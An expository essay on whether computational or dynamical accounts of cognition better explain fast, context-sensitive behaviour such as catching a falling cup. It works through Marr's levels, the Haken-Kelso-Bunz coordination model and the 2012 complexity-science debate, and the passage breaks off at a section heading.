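# Computational and dynamical accounts of cognition: the test of speed and context sensitivity

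## The two approaches and the dispute over speed and context

Cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, has more than one account of what it takes to explain a thought or an action. The computational approach treats cognition as information processing. It explains how people see, remember or act by giving the function they compute and the procedure that computes it. The dynamical approach explains cognition by describing how a system's state changes over time as its parts influence one another, usually with differential equations. Some dynamical theorists argue that computational models cannot explain the speed of human behaviour or its sensitivity to context.

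Someone who drops a cup in mid-conversation can sometimes catch it, even though a cup falling from a height of one metre drops 30 centimetres in the first quarter of a second and reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds. The free arm reaches out, the fingers open to roughly the width of the cup, the trunk and legs shift to keep the body upright, and the person keeps talking almost without pause. Dynamical theorists call this ultrafast cognition, meaning perception or action so quick that it seems to leave little or no time for step-by-step processing.

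Small changes in circumstances alter what the person does. If the cup holds boiling tea, both hands may jerk away from it. If a laptop lies underneath, the person may bat the cup aside. If the friend across the table has just said "careful", the person was probably already gripping the cup more tightly, and it may never slip. This dependence of behaviour on details of situation and history, including seemingly trivial ones, is called context sensitivity. In *Learning From the Body About the Mind*, Riley, Shockley and Van Orden (2012) argued that cognitive science has to confront both speed and context sensitivity, and proposed that it borrow its answer from the study of bodily movement.

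The catch seems hard to explain computationally, for two reasons. If sensing, deciding and planning happen one after another, each takes up part of that quarter of a second. And almost anything about the situation might bear on the catch, so a system that searched everything it knew for what mattered would not finish before the cup broke. Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of finding what is relevant without examining everything.

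### What a computational explanation contains

In the computational approach, a computation is a systematic transformation of inputs into outputs. The complete pairing of inputs with outputs is the function, and the finite procedure that produces the right output for each input is the algorithm. An algorithm may run one step at a time or in millions of places at once, in silicon or in nerve tissue. The approach therefore does not require cognition to work like a desktop computer, with a central processor that executes one instruction after another.

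David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, gave this idea its standard form in his book *Vision* (1982). He separated three levels at which a scientist can explain an information-processing system, and the cup supplies an example of each:

- At the computational level the scientist states what function the system computes and why it suits the task: from the seen and felt motion of the cup to a movement that puts a hand under it before it lands.
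- At the algorithmic level the scientist states the procedure and the representations it works on: estimate the cup's velocity, project its position a tenth of a second ahead, steer the hand there, repeat.
- At the implementational level the scientist describes the physical machinery: neurons in the visual and motor parts of the brain, the spinal cord, the muscles of the arm.

Marr's "computational level" is thus only one part of the computational approach. His levels also do not correspond to the sizes of a system's parts. Bayesian models describe how a system should revise its estimates as evidence comes in, and researchers usually use them to specify the computational level. But Boccignone and Cordeschi (2015) point out in *What Levels of Explanation in the Behavioural Sciences?* that researchers have applied these models even to changes at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

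Marr's scheme also clarifies what an objection from speed would have to show. A function itself has no speed; the time taken depends on the procedure used to compute it and on what carries out that procedure. Multiplication, for example, is slow when done by long multiplication on paper and quick on a pocket calculator. So someone who thinks that computation is too slow to catch the cup may mean that one particular procedure, run on neurons, would take too long. That may well be true, but other procedures might still be fast enough. Or the critic may mean that every procedure for the function would take too long. This claim is much stronger, and measuring how quickly people respond is not enough to establish it.

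### States, attractors and constraints

Riley and Holden (2012), in *Dynamics of cognition*, define a dynamical system as one whose state evolves over time according to a rule. The state is the set of values of all the system's variables at a given moment. If every possible state is pictured as a point in a space, the changing state traces a path, called a trajectory, through that space. An attractor is a state or pattern towards which the system moves from nearby states. A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of attractors as an outside condition, called a parameter, varies.

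One well-known equation shows all of these at work. It comes from the physicists Hermann Haken and Herbert Bunz and the psychologist Scott Kelso, and it describes people who wag their two index fingers in rhythm:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

The state is a single number, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. The fingers move as mirror images (in phase) when φ = 0 and like a pair of windscreen wipers (anti-phase) when φ = π. The left side of the equation is the rate at which φ changes, and the positive numbers a and b set the strength of two influences on that rate. The right side is zero at both φ = 0 and φ = π, so fingers moving exactly in either pattern stay in it.

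To test whether each pattern is stable, let ε be a small deviation from it. Near φ = 0 the equation reduces to dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε, so the deviation always shrinks, and the in-phase pattern is an attractor at every speed. Near φ = π it reduces to dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε, so the deviation shrinks only if b/a is greater than one quarter. In the model this ratio falls as the fingers move faster, so there are two attractors at slow speeds. When the ratio drops to one quarter, a bifurcation occurs: the anti-phase attractor disappears, and fingers that began in anti-phase, like windscreen wipers, shift into the in-phase mirror pattern. People who try the task and keep speeding up make the same switch.

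The same algebra shows how long settling takes. With a and b both set to 1 per second (values chosen for illustration), a small disturbance of the in-phase pattern shrinks to a little over a third of its size in 0.2 seconds. If b is lowered to 0.3, close to the bifurcation, a small disturbance of the anti-phase pattern takes five seconds to shrink as much. So a system that "just settles" can be quick or very slow, depending on the pattern and the parameter values.

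Attractors can also make behaviour depend on history. Riley and Holden describe experiments on speech in which listeners hear an "s", a short silence and then "ay". They hear "say" when the silence is brief and "stay" when it is longer. The length at which the perceived word changes depends on whether the experimenter has been lengthening or shortening the silence from trial to trial. Over a middle range both words are attractors, and the listener keeps hearing the word from the previous trial. Physicists call this dependence on direction hysteresis. It is a modest but well-defined case of context sensitivity, because the same sound is heard differently depending on what came before.

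Dynamical theorists add to this mathematics the idea of self-organisation, in which parts interact to form an ordered pattern without any part directing the rest. A standard example is a shallow layer of liquid heated from below by a flame. Once the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top, the liquid begins to circulate in regular rolls, though no molecule directs the others. Riley and Holden contrast this with "other-organisation", in which a special component or an outside agent commands the other parts. Self-organisation is attractive in psychology because a theory that explains orderly behaviour by an inner controller must also explain the controller, and may end up with a little person inside the head who does the intelligent work. Psychologists can avoid this problem if order can form without a controller.

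Constraints determine which pattern occurs. A constraint is anything in the body, task, history or surroundings that narrows the set of possible behaviours. The length of the arm limits where the hand can meet the cup. The cup's weight and slipperiness determine how firmly the hand must grip it. A long reach shifts the body's balance, so the trunk must adjust as the arm moves to keep the person upright. Constraint satisfaction is reaching a configuration of many parts that meets all the constraints, or as many as possible. On the dynamical account of the catch, muscles and joints form a synergy, a temporary group of body parts that acts as one unit for a task, and the brain, body and cup together settle into a configuration that the constraints allow.

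Both approaches use constraint satisfaction, though, and it did not originate with the dynamicists. Computer scientists have long studied it as a formal problem. They specify a set of variables, the values each can take and the combinations the constraints forbid, then ask how long it takes to find an assignment that breaks no constraint. For some families of these problems, every method appears to take a very long time. Iris van Rooij, a Dutch cognitive scientist, started from this difficulty in her 2012 reply to the dynamicists.

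### From symbol processing to complex systems

In the 1970s the computational approach had a more specific form than the one set out above. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described physical symbol systems, which are machines that build and rearrange structures of symbols according to rules. They proposed that such a system has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything intelligent will turn out to be one. McClelland (2010) summarises the idea as viewing both human and artificial minds as symbol-processing machines.

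Connectionism became its main rival in the 1980s. Connectionists model cognition with networks of simple units that pass activation to one another over weighted connections. A positive weight between two units acts as a soft constraint that if one is active, the other should be too. In many of these networks, an input changes the units' activations until they settle into a state that satisfies most of the constraints. Connectionism fits badly into a debate between computational and dynamical accounts because its networks are dynamical systems with attractors, and they also compute functions by definite procedures that researchers run on ordinary computers. McClelland, a leading connectionist, thought "emergence" was the best label for what the alternatives to the symbolic approach have in common.

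The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the best-known statement of the dynamical alternative in 1998. He had earlier proposed the Watt governor, a device that steadies a steam engine without calculating anything, as a better model of cognition than the digital computer. His dynamical hypothesis has two parts. The nature hypothesis is that every kind of cognitive performance in people and other animals is the behaviour of some dynamical system, whose variables are at the level of the performance itself. The knowledge hypothesis is that researchers can and should understand cognition with dynamical models and concepts. Either could be true without the other. The brain might be a dynamical system too complicated for anyone to understand in those terms, or dynamical equations might be useful summaries of what is fundamentally a digital computer.

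Van Gelder needed a restricted sense of "dynamical" because, in the widest sense, a dynamical system is anything that changes by a rule, including a laptop. He therefore reserved the word for quantitative systems, in which distances between states, and usually amounts of elapsed time, affect what happens next. A digital computer, as he described it, is not quantitative in this sense because it passes through discrete states and only their order matters. He was therefore arguing against the digital computer as a model of the mind. A computational approach in the broad sense requires only a function and a procedure, so arguments against the narrow version do not automatically apply to it.

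Dynamical research was more varied than the slogan suggested. Zednik (2009), in *The Varieties of Dynamicism*, sorts it into three families. Researchers in Kelso's tradition write a few equations for the behaviour of a whole system and leave out internal representations. Dynamic field theorists model patterns of activation that build up and decay, for instance over the places to which an infant might reach, and some of them call these patterns representations. A third group evolves simulated creatures on a computer and analyses how each creature's artificial nervous system interacts with its body and surroundings. Only the first family fits the common picture of dynamical research as rejecting representations, and even there Zednik sees room for compromise. Kelso presented the finger equation as removing the need for a neural mechanism that switches between patterns, but the equation is compatible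 with such a mechanism because it describes only observable behaviour. The later essay *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* goes further and rejects the idea of a single dynamical hypothesis, arguing that the mathematical concept of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything.

The theorists who pressed the argument from speed and context belong to a narrower and more radical strand, with centres at the University of Cincinnati and the University of Connecticut. They drew on complexity science, the study of systems in which many interacting parts produce order at several scales at once. *Abduction and Deduction in Dynamical Cognitive Science*, a history of this strand, describes it as treating cognitive systems as interaction-dominant, noncomputational and nonmodular. In an interaction-dominant system, the interactions among the parts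 determine behaviour more than the parts themselves do. If human cognition works like that, the usual strategy of splitting the mind into components such as perception, memory and planning, and then timing each of them, is mistaken.

Guy Van Orden, John Holden and Michael Turvey made an early and contested case for this view in 2003. They studied the trial-to-trial variation in people's response times, which most experimenters average away, and argued that it contains 1/f noise, a pattern of fluctuation in which slower changes are larger. In a 2005 reply to critics, they restated their claim that one may expect such noise if the behaviour of living beings is self-organising. Much of the later dispute has been about how far this link falls short of proof.

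Stephen, Boncoddo and colleagues (2009), at Connecticut, extended the programme to abstract thought in *The dynamics of insight*. They treated the moment at which a person discovers a mathematical relation as a phase transition, an abrupt reorganisation like the freezing of water. Hollis, Kloos and Van Orden (2009), in *Origins of Order in Cognitive Activity*, discussed Frederic Bartlett's classic work on remembering, in which British students read a Native American story twice and retold it after intervals ranging from minutes to years, reinterpreting parts of it as they did so. Such remembering fits poorly with the picture of memory as a store from which a machine fetches a file.

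Stepp (2011) observed that computational, connectionist and dynamical researchers have mostly coexisted since the field began, despite periodic efforts by one camp to eliminate the others.

### The 2012 exchange

In January 2012 the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* devoted the first part of an issue to the complex-systems strand, with four target articles, five commentaries and a reply. Van Orden and Stephen's (2012) introduction, *Is Cognitive Science Usefully Cast as Complexity Science?*, focused on qualitative change. They illustrated it with the series of small shifts in behaviour and emotion that might lead from "Are you busy tonight?" to "Let's get married!" They noted that researchers in most laboratory studies compare average performance between conditions and take for granted that the averages are stable. If cognition is constantly reorganising itself, an average may provide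 little information about the system that produced it.

Van Orden and Stephen also explained that the school's experimenters look for signs that theory predicts near a tipping point. One is criticality, the condition of a system poised at the boundary between qualitatively different patterns. Another is metastability, in which the system hovers among several possible patterns without settling in any. A system poised in this way needs only a slight push to reorganise, so a trivial detail could quickly select the response to the falling cup. They wrote that it was still an open question whether the findings so far were enough to justify a change in how cognitive scientists work.

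The target article by Riley, Shockley and Van Orden ties speed and context together most directly. They argued that scientists who study movement once faced similar paradoxes about how a body with so many moving parts could act so quickly and aptly, and avoided them by treating coordination as self-organisation. They argued that cognition should be treated the same way. In their account, an action emerges through "ultrafast symmetry breaking", in which several responses are equally available and a small difference tips brain and body together into one of them. On this view, the action is partly made up of details of history and surroundings that a computational theorist might count as background.

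According to many theories of conversation, people decide what to say using specialised knowledge, perhaps a dedicated mental module, that selects suitable words for the situation. Raymond Gibbs and Van Orden thought that these theories fail to explain why speakers are both so regular and so variable. They proposed that the history of the conversation and the fine details of the occasion bring the speaker close to a critical point, from which an utterance emerges without a module choosing it.

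Silberstein and Chemero (2012), in *Complexity and Extended Phenomenological-Cognitive Systems*, made the boldest philosophical claim of the four. They argued that brain, body and niche (the part of the surroundings that an organism lives in and acts on) form a single cognitive system, so tightly coupled that cognition can be explained without representations or computation. They also treated cognition and conscious experience as a single phenomenon and dismissed the hard problem of consciousness. That is a much larger claim, and the dispute over speed and context does not depend on it.

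James Dixon, Holden, Daniel Mirman and Damian Stephen studied how new cognitive structure develops, both in sudden insight when a person solves a problem and in the reorganisation that follows brain damage. They looked for the answer in the flow of energy through the body at many timescales, which they measured through multifractality, a pattern in which the relation between the size of fluctuations and their timescale itself varies. Their argument concerns speed and context only indirectly, but if they are right, information processing is at most one part of a wider physical process.

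The commentators were sceptical, as several titles in dblp's listing of *Topics in Cognitive Science, Volume 4* (2012) suggest. They include "Rhetoric or Revolution" by Chris Eliasmith, who builds large models of the brain, "Why I Am Not a Dynamicist" by Matthew Botvinick, and "Useful Theories Make Predictions" by Andrew Howes. Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Farrell (2012), in *Abstract concepts require concrete models*, were the bluntest. They wrote that after more than fifteen years the dynamical approach had produced promises, "colorful verbiage" and statistical analyses of doubtful relevance, and had arguably failed to provide concrete insight into how people perceive, think, decide and act. They did not reject dynamics as such, but wanted formal models that make definite predictions, that data could refute, and that researchers could compare with traditional models.

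In her commentary, van Rooij agreed with the dynamicists that the computational approach faces considerable explanatory challenges, and asked whether self-organisation does any better.

Stephen and Van Orden replied to all five. They traced part of the disagreement to incompatible starting assumptions. Traditional cognitive scientists look for components that interact by computational rules, whereas complexity scientists treat the interactions as primary. They allowed that either assumption could be a reasonable guess in advance, but argued that recent evidence favoured interactions and that the commentators had not dealt with it. They answered the complaint about evidence more directly than the complaint about models. A theorist can accept that interactions dominate and still want to know which equations describe the settling, and how long it takes, for a particular act such as catching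 the cup.

Dynamicists of the complex-systems strand hold that people act quickly and respond to trivial details because brain, body and world jointly settle into a pattern that satisfies the constraints of the moment, with no need for computation first. Defenders of the computational approach hold that information processing can also be fast and sensitive to context, given suitable procedures and machinery, and that a rival must show its value through models that predict what people do. Van Rooij argues that settling takes time too, and that for some systems of constraints no procedure, self-organised or otherwise, can reliably find the right configuration in a realistic time. Dynamicists, in van Rooij's view, therefore still have to explain how human brains and bodies manage it.

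## The case for self-organisation across brain, body and world

Much of what people do is orderly. They reach for the right cup, finish their sentences and remember a story as a coherent whole. Hollis and colleagues think that cognitive psychologists usually explain this order wrongly, by attributing it to parts of the mind that are already orderly: detectors for edges and speech sounds, stored concepts, and executive functions that plan and choose. On this view the mind is like a clock, which keeps regular time because its gears are regular. The dynamicists' case for self-organisation begins by rejecting this explanation.

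### The argument against ordered components

The argument runs as follows:

1. If stable, ordered components produced behaviour, the same conditions would produce the same behaviour time after time. Superficial changes in context would make no difference, and each response would take long enough for the components to do their work in turn.
2. People almost never do exactly the same thing twice, and small changes in context often change what they do.
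3. Some perceptions and actions come so quickly that they leave little or no time for such work.
4. The order in behaviour therefore does not come from ordered components.

Some of the evidence that behaviour varies comes from everyday observation. A carpenter's arm takes a slightly different path with each swing of the hammer. Someone who makes the same point twice words it differently the second time, and a speaker who repeats the exact words sounds stubborn or sarcastic. Context also affects behaviour where one might not expect it to. Hollis and colleagues cite adults whose performance on mathematical problems changes with how the problems are laid out in space. They also cite patients with brain damage who speak in a clipped, telegraphic style in one task and use the wrong word endings in another, although researchers have sometimes treated these symptoms as signs of opposite disorders.

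Kloos and Van Orden (2009), in *Soft-Assembled Mechanisms for the Unified Theory*, argue that the task helps produce the rule a child appears to follow. In a well-known task, a child looks at a balance beam with weights on its pegs and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. Children's answers seem to follow one of four rules, ranging from "the side with more weights goes down" to the correct rule, which multiplies weight by distance from the pivot. But when experimenters let children adjust the weights and their positions, the children added weight and distance together, which matches none of the four. When children could feel how distance affects balance, they went by distance alone. Kloos and Van Orden conclude that no experiment can reveal a child's "true" competence independently of the task.

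*Ultrafast cognition* (Wallot and Van Orden, 2012) objects to theories in which deciding takes measurable time beyond the minimum that nerve signals need to get from eye to hand. If people sometimes respond accurately within that minimum, no time is left for deciding. Reaction-time experiments can test whether they ever do.

Defenders of components can explain the variety in several ways, and Hollis and colleagues object to each. Modellers can add random noise to a component's output, but the variation between trials is not simply random. They can also let the system learn, so that it is never in quite the same state twice. Hollis and colleagues find this plausible but incomplete, because people sometimes learn something in a single trial and even heavily practised movements keep fluctuating. Theorists can posit a separate mental structure for each distinct kind of behaviour, but then they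 need a principle for when to stop, since planning a retirement and scratching an itch are both distinct kinds of behaviour. Finally, they can say that the same components combine differently in different contexts, but Hollis and colleagues reply that, in that case, no data reliably identify a component apart from the context in which it was measured.

That last reply makes it hard to list the mind's parts, but it does not show that the mind has none. The argument's opening premise is also too strong. A stable component can still produce varied behaviour if context or its own history affects it. Hollis and colleagues give an example themselves, though for another purpose. In 1953 Grey Walter described small robots, which he called tortoises, that had fixed tendencies to approach light and to avoid light that was too bright. When one with a lamp on its front stood before a mirror, it began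 "twittering, and jigging like a clumsy Narcissus", although nobody had rewired it. The argument therefore counts only against components that respond in the same way whatever the context, which is how many laboratory psychologists thought of them.

Hollis and colleagues also object that the components' own order needs explaining. Suppose a stored schema of how stories go led Bartlett's students to retell the Native American tale in a more British form. Something must have given the schema its order. A theorist can appeal to an executive that organises the schemas, but this comes close to bringing back the homunculus, or little person in the head. Otherwise, the theorist has to treat the components as automatic devices and leave their order unexplained.

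The homunculus half of this charge has a standard answer. An executive need not be as clever as the person it helps to explain. If it consists of simpler devices, and those of simpler ones still, the theorist eventually reaches parts such as switches and counters that need no intelligence. The other half has more force, but it concerns origins, and one can explain how a clock keeps time by describing its gears without knowing who cut them. The origin of the mind's structure still has to be explained eventually, and learning and evolution are the obvious candidates for computational theorists and dynamicists alike. Dynamicists can fairly claim that a theory in which order forms out of disorder would explain both how the mind works and how its structure arose.

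### From constraints to an act

Hollis and colleagues start their own proposal from the number of things a body could do. Even a simple reach involves many joints and muscles, which could combine in indefinitely many ways, so something has to narrow the possibilities. In their account, constraints do this before the act occurs. When the cup slips, the position of the arm, the edge of the table and a lifetime of handling cups have already ruled out nearly everything the person might do.

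Constraints in this sense change how likely an act is rather than causing it. Hollis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a memory experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". About half the time, they falsely recall the word "sleep", which was not on the list. Hollis and colleagues prefer to say that the list made "sleep" a likely response and that each participant's state of mind at that moment determined whether they gave it. A theorist could instead say that a mental schema for sleep caused the error in those cases.

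The same experiments show that the effect of a set of constraints cannot be predicted by measuring each one separately and adding the results. Lengthening the list with up to three more words related in meaning leaves the rate of false memories unchanged. Adding a single word that sounds like the missing one, such as "keep", raises the rate sharply, and adding three doubles it. Both approaches have to account for such interactions, which also matter for how hard constraints are to satisfy.

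Usually more than one act remains possible. Hollis and colleagues compare this to viewing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see alternately in two orientations. Before the viewer settles on one, both are about equally likely, while seeing a flat pattern of lines is possible but less likely. Hollis and colleagues call this graded set of possibilities a gradient of uncertainty. Each eye movement alters it slightly, which is why the cube keeps flipping although the drawing stays the same.

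When the constraints favouring different acts nearly balance, the system is close to criticality. On this account, it reaches that point by itself. Interactions among local processes that fit the context grow stronger and draw in other processes, until every part of the brain and body affects every other. An ordinary self-organising system would then settle in an attractor. Hollis and colleagues propose that living systems instead hover near several attractors in a metastable state, but admit that why they would tend towards this state is unknown.

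A minor event can then decide between the options, which *Learning From the Body About the Mind* calls symmetry breaking. Wallot and Van Orden add that the balanced state is anticipatory, because the options in it already suit the situation. A person whose free hand is raised in a gesture when the cup slips may bat it aside, whereas someone with a hand resting on the table would have grabbed it. No part of the brain has to look up the hand's position and weigh it against other considerations, because that position already helps keep the options in balance.

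### Synergies and the blue-collar brain

Many muscles have to work together to carry out whichever act wins, and this coordination provides some of the dynamicists' most persuasive evidence. In one experiment that Kloos and Van Orden describe, a device unexpectedly pulls on a person's jaw in the middle of a word. The upper and lower lips immediately adjust their movements to compensate, and listeners cannot tell the disturbed speech from the undisturbed. The compensation also fits the word being spoken. For as long as the word lasts, the jaw and lips form a synergy that produces an intelligible sound.

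Michael Turvey and Claudia Carello introduced the terms "hard-assembled" and "soft-assembled" for two kinds of mechanism. A hard-assembled mechanism, like an ordinary component, exists before the task, lies dormant when not needed and works the same way wherever it is active. A rule for balance beams stored in a child's memory would be an example. A soft-assembled mechanism forms only while brain and body carry out a particular act in particular surroundings. The muscles, tendons and nerve cells last, but the pattern of control among them exists only during the movement. If all cognition is soft-assembled, it is a mistake to look for a mechanism that a child "has" between tasks.

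The jaw experiment shows that such temporary units exist, but it is less clear how the right ones form. Dotov (2014), in *Putting reins on the brain*, accepts soft assembly but objects that it does little to explain what drives the parts to assemble as they do. A snowflake, for example, is a spontaneous ordered pattern, but it has no function. Dotov argues that useful self-organisation takes place in the animal and its surroundings together, so the surroundings help to determine which pattern forms.

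Van Orden, Hollis and Wallot (2012) propose a similar idea in *The blue-collar brain*. Most neuroscientists study how the brain controls the body. Van Orden and colleagues argue that the body also controls the brain, and that the brain does much of the labour for behaviour that the body directs. In their comparison with an office and a factory, the brain does blue-collar work, while synergies across the whole body have the white-collar role. They picture the body as a structure in which a web of tension holds the rigid parts in place.

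Dotov traces the idea to a difference in timescale. Nerve cells change state within milliseconds, whereas an arm takes some hundreds of milliseconds to swing, and a table may stay where it is for years. When a fast process and a slow one influence each other, the slow one can act almost as a fixed condition for the fast one. A single equation illustrates this. Let s be a slowly changing quantity, such as the position of an arm, and let x be a quick neural variable that it attracts:

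$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x - s}{\tau}$$

If τ is 10 milliseconds and the arm moves steadily, x soon lags s by about 10 milliseconds, so the arm's course almost completely determines x. Hermann Haken, the physicist behind the finger equation, developed a general and much more elaborate version of this called the slaving principle. In his version, the slow quantity is typically a pattern that the fast parts themselves create. Dotov borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a dense traffic jam. The jam consists only of moving cars, but it determines how they move, so how hard any one driver accelerates hardly affects when that driver gets through.

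The principle is sound, and it helps with speed in one respect. If the body's posture and the table's layout already confine neural activity to a few patterns, the brain has less left to settle when the cup slips. But this does not clearly justify calling the body the manager. Slow processes constrain faster ones, but fast processes can also control slower ones, as when a helmsman turns a wheel in seconds to steer a ship that comes round over minutes. Research on movement also gives a mixed picture. Engineers have built mechanical legs that walk with a stable gait without motors, sensors or anything like a brain, which shows how much a body's mechanics can contribute. But *Body Mechanics, Optimality, and Sensory Feedback* (2023), which discusses these machines, concludes that mechanics alone cannot produce the full range of useful human behaviour, so commands from the brain have to work with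 the mechanics and exploit them.

Dotov also recognises that a brain controlled by its surroundings would get stuck. An animal absorbed in feeding has to be able to stop when a predator appears. So the brain needs patterns stable enough to sustain an activity but loose enough to abandon quickly, and Dotov suggests that metastability supplies both. This balance may fail in Parkinson's disease. Some patients can stand and walk well but have great difficulty switching between the two. Stripes on the floor or a regular beat can help them start walking. On the dynamical account, the patients' patterns have become too stable, and the stripes add a constraint strong enough to shift them. But the disease affects the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select some actions and inhibit others, so a computational theorist can explain the same symptoms as a fault in selection.

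### Two fingers and a tipping point

All this is rather loose. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger-wagging is where the dynamicists' vocabulary of attractors, tipping points and small pushes becomes exact enough to test. Fuchs and Kelso, in *Movement Coordination*, treat its equation for relative phase as the basic law of coordination:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

*The motionable mind* (Kelso, 2025) lists the observations that the model had to explain. These include the finding that people switch from the windscreen-wiper pattern (anti-phase) to the mirror pattern (in-phase) but not the other way, even when they slow down again. The model accounts for the lack of a reverse switch because in-phase is an attractor at every speed.

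As the fingers speed up, b/a falls, and anti-phase stops being an attractor when the ratio drops below one quarter. The threshold comes from setting φ = π + ε, with ε small. Since sin(π + ε) = −sin ε and sin(2π + 2ε) = sin 2ε, and the sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle, the equation reduces to dε/dt = −(4b − a)ε. Its solution is an exponential, which shrinks only if 4b is greater than a:

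$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0\, e^{-(4b-a)t}$$

This solution also gives the relaxation time, in which a small deviation shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size. It is 1/(4b − a). There is also a limit to how large a disturbance the pattern can survive. The right side of the original equation is zero at one further pair of points, where cos φ = −a/(4b). These are unstable and mark the edges of the region from which the fingers return to anti-phase. A push that carries φ beyond an edge sends them to the in-phase pattern. With a fixed at 1, the two quantities change as follows when b falls towards the critical value of 0.25:

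| b | Relaxation time of anti-phase | Push needed to dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 76° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60° |
| 0.3 | 5 | 34° |
| 0.26 | 25 | 16° |

The model's state behaves like a ball in a valley. As b/a falls, the valley becomes shallower, so the ball is easier to knock out and takes longer to roll back to the bottom. Physicists call this slower return critical slowing down. Random jostling that hardly moved the ball before also now carries it a long way, an effect called critical fluctuations. In the model, constant weak noise produces deviations nearly nine times as large at b = 0.26 as at b = 1. Kelso reports that experiments confirmed the model's predictions near the switch, including the distribution of switching times. Few theories in psychology have passed such a specific test, so dynamicists have good reason to take the approach seriously for movement.

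Kelso also points out that the equation leaves out the participants' instructions, which were to let the pattern change if they felt it starting to. People who try to hold on can keep up anti-phase at speeds where it would otherwise break down, although once they have switched at high speed they cannot get it back by trying. Theorists can represent this effort by an extra term that deepens the valley, and Kelso suggests that it may instead show up as a change in the size of the fluctuations. Kelso acknowledges that either way the intention comes from outside the equation, and regards the physical description as incomplete for this reason. This gap is awkward for anyone who faults computational theories for relying on an unexplained executive, since the participant's decision to let go or hold on partly determines whether the pattern changes, and the model does not explain that decision.

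### Whether a poised system can act at once

In the finger model, a small push near the critical state does not produce a quick change in behaviour, contrary to the claim by Hollis and colleagues that even a minuscule additional constraint there "will enact behavior immediately". The fingers become easier to dislodge as b/a falls, and in that sense more sensitive to small events. But the flattening that lowers the walls of the valley also takes away the slope that would move the fingers along. With a at 1 per second and b at 0.26, a push of 20 degrees gets them over the edge, but they then need about 13 seconds to drift halfway to the mirror pattern. Exactly at the critical point the movement is even slower, because the force on a small deviation is proportional to its cube, and a deviation of about 6 degrees takes roughly 100 seconds to become large.

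These times depend on a, which sets the pace of the whole system. If a were 100 per second, the relaxation time at b/a = 0.26 would be a quarter of a second instead of 25 seconds, so the model does not prove that a poised nervous system is slow in absolute terms. But with a fixed, reducing b/a from 1 to 0.26 lengthens the relaxation time 75-fold, which makes it hard to see how criticality could be the reason people act quickly.

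The best reply is that the slow part happens before the stimulus arrives. Kloos and Van Orden describe the critical state as preparation, which the stimulus then collapses into one of the available acts. A runner may take several seconds to get into position in the starting blocks, but no one counts that time as part of the reaction to the gun. If brain and body have already settled into a balance among suitable acts, critical slowing has affected the preparation and need not affect the act.

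For this to work, the stimulus has to do more than nudge the system, because a nudge on flat ground has slow effects. It has to change the ground. That is a reasonable thing to suppose about a falling cup, which is a large change in the constraints and so, in the terms of the model, would alter a and b as well as φ. Imagine that the fingers are waiting in anti-phase at b = 0.26 when the required pace suddenly becomes so high that b drops to zero. The valley turns into a hilltop with steep sides. A deviation of 20 degrees now reaches 90 degrees in 1.7 seconds, where before it took 13. Smaller deviations take longer, but not by much: one degree needs 4.7 seconds and a tenth of a degree 7.0, so a deviation ten times smaller costs only 2.3 seconds more. (With a at 20 per second, all these times would be twenty times shorter, and one degree would grow to 90 in about a quarter of a second.)

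The large change thus makes the fall fast, and the tiny deviation determines its direction. With two fingers, both sides of the hill lead to the same mirror pattern. In a system with more options, they could lead to different acts, such as grabbing the cup and batting it aside, and a trivial detail could then decide between them very quickly. This is a coherent mechanism for behaviour that is both quick and sensitive to context. It gives criticality a smaller role than Hollis and colleagues do, because being poised keeps several acts available while the speed comes from the slope that the stimulus creates.

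It also makes everything depend on good preparation. A participant in a laboratory knows in advance which two keys to press, but the person talking across the table had no warning that the cup would slip, and the acts available at that moment still had to include a workable catch. Kloos and Van Orden hold that people continually update a set of suitable acts, as they must to keep pace with changing surroundings. They may be right, but each update also requires satisfying constraints, and an equation with one variable and two patterns doesn't show how long that takes when there are hundreds of constraints and many of them conflict.

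## How computational models account for speed and context

The dynamicists' argument against ordered components is strongest against a chain of parts that work one after another and process every situation the same way. Computational theorists have also proposed models in which many units work at once, or in which most of the computation happens beforehand, during learning. In other models, units excite and inhibit one another until they settle on an interpretation. Context can enter any of these models as extra evidence, or as a control signal that changes which parts drive the response.

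### Parallel processing and learning in advance

Neurons are slow, and *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, by O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, puts the brain's central loop, in which one controlled step of thought follows another, at about 20 cycles per second. At that rate, five steps take a quarter of a second, the time in which the cup falls 30 centimetres. Recognising the cup by comparing it with 10,000 familiar objects, one per step, could take the person more than eight minutes.

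Parallel processing removes most of this delay. Suppose that 10,000 groups of neurons each compare the image with a different object at once. The brain could then pick the best match through a knockout tournament. Each round halves the field, so 14 rounds are enough to find the winner among 10,000. At 10 milliseconds a round (a figure chosen for illustration), that takes 140 milliseconds. The tournament still involves 9,999 comparisons, so parallel processing shortens the sequence of steps without reducing the total work. It requires extra machinery, which the brain has in abundance. O'Reilly and colleagues note that a typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, combines roughly 10,000 inputs. Its response can therefore depend on a great deal of context at once.

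Learning reduces the work needed at the moment of acting. O'Reilly and colleagues compare two problems in mental arithmetic. To multiply 42 by 17, most adults go through a series of steps and keep track of the partial results. To multiply 42 by 10, they recognise a special case and answer almost at once. Chess experts, too, owe much of their skill to recognising familiar patterns. A neural network stores the results of such practice in the weights of its connections, so an input can then produce a response in a single pass, without any search. Someone who has handled cups for decades may reach for a falling one in much the same way.

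A network that only stored past cases would be extremely sensitive to context but could not handle new situations. Thirty yes-or-no details about a situation can combine in more than a billion ways, and nobody has encountered them all. The network therefore has to generalise, responding to new combinations based on their resemblance to old ones. If the resemblance is misleading, the response may be quick but wrong.

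### Networks that settle

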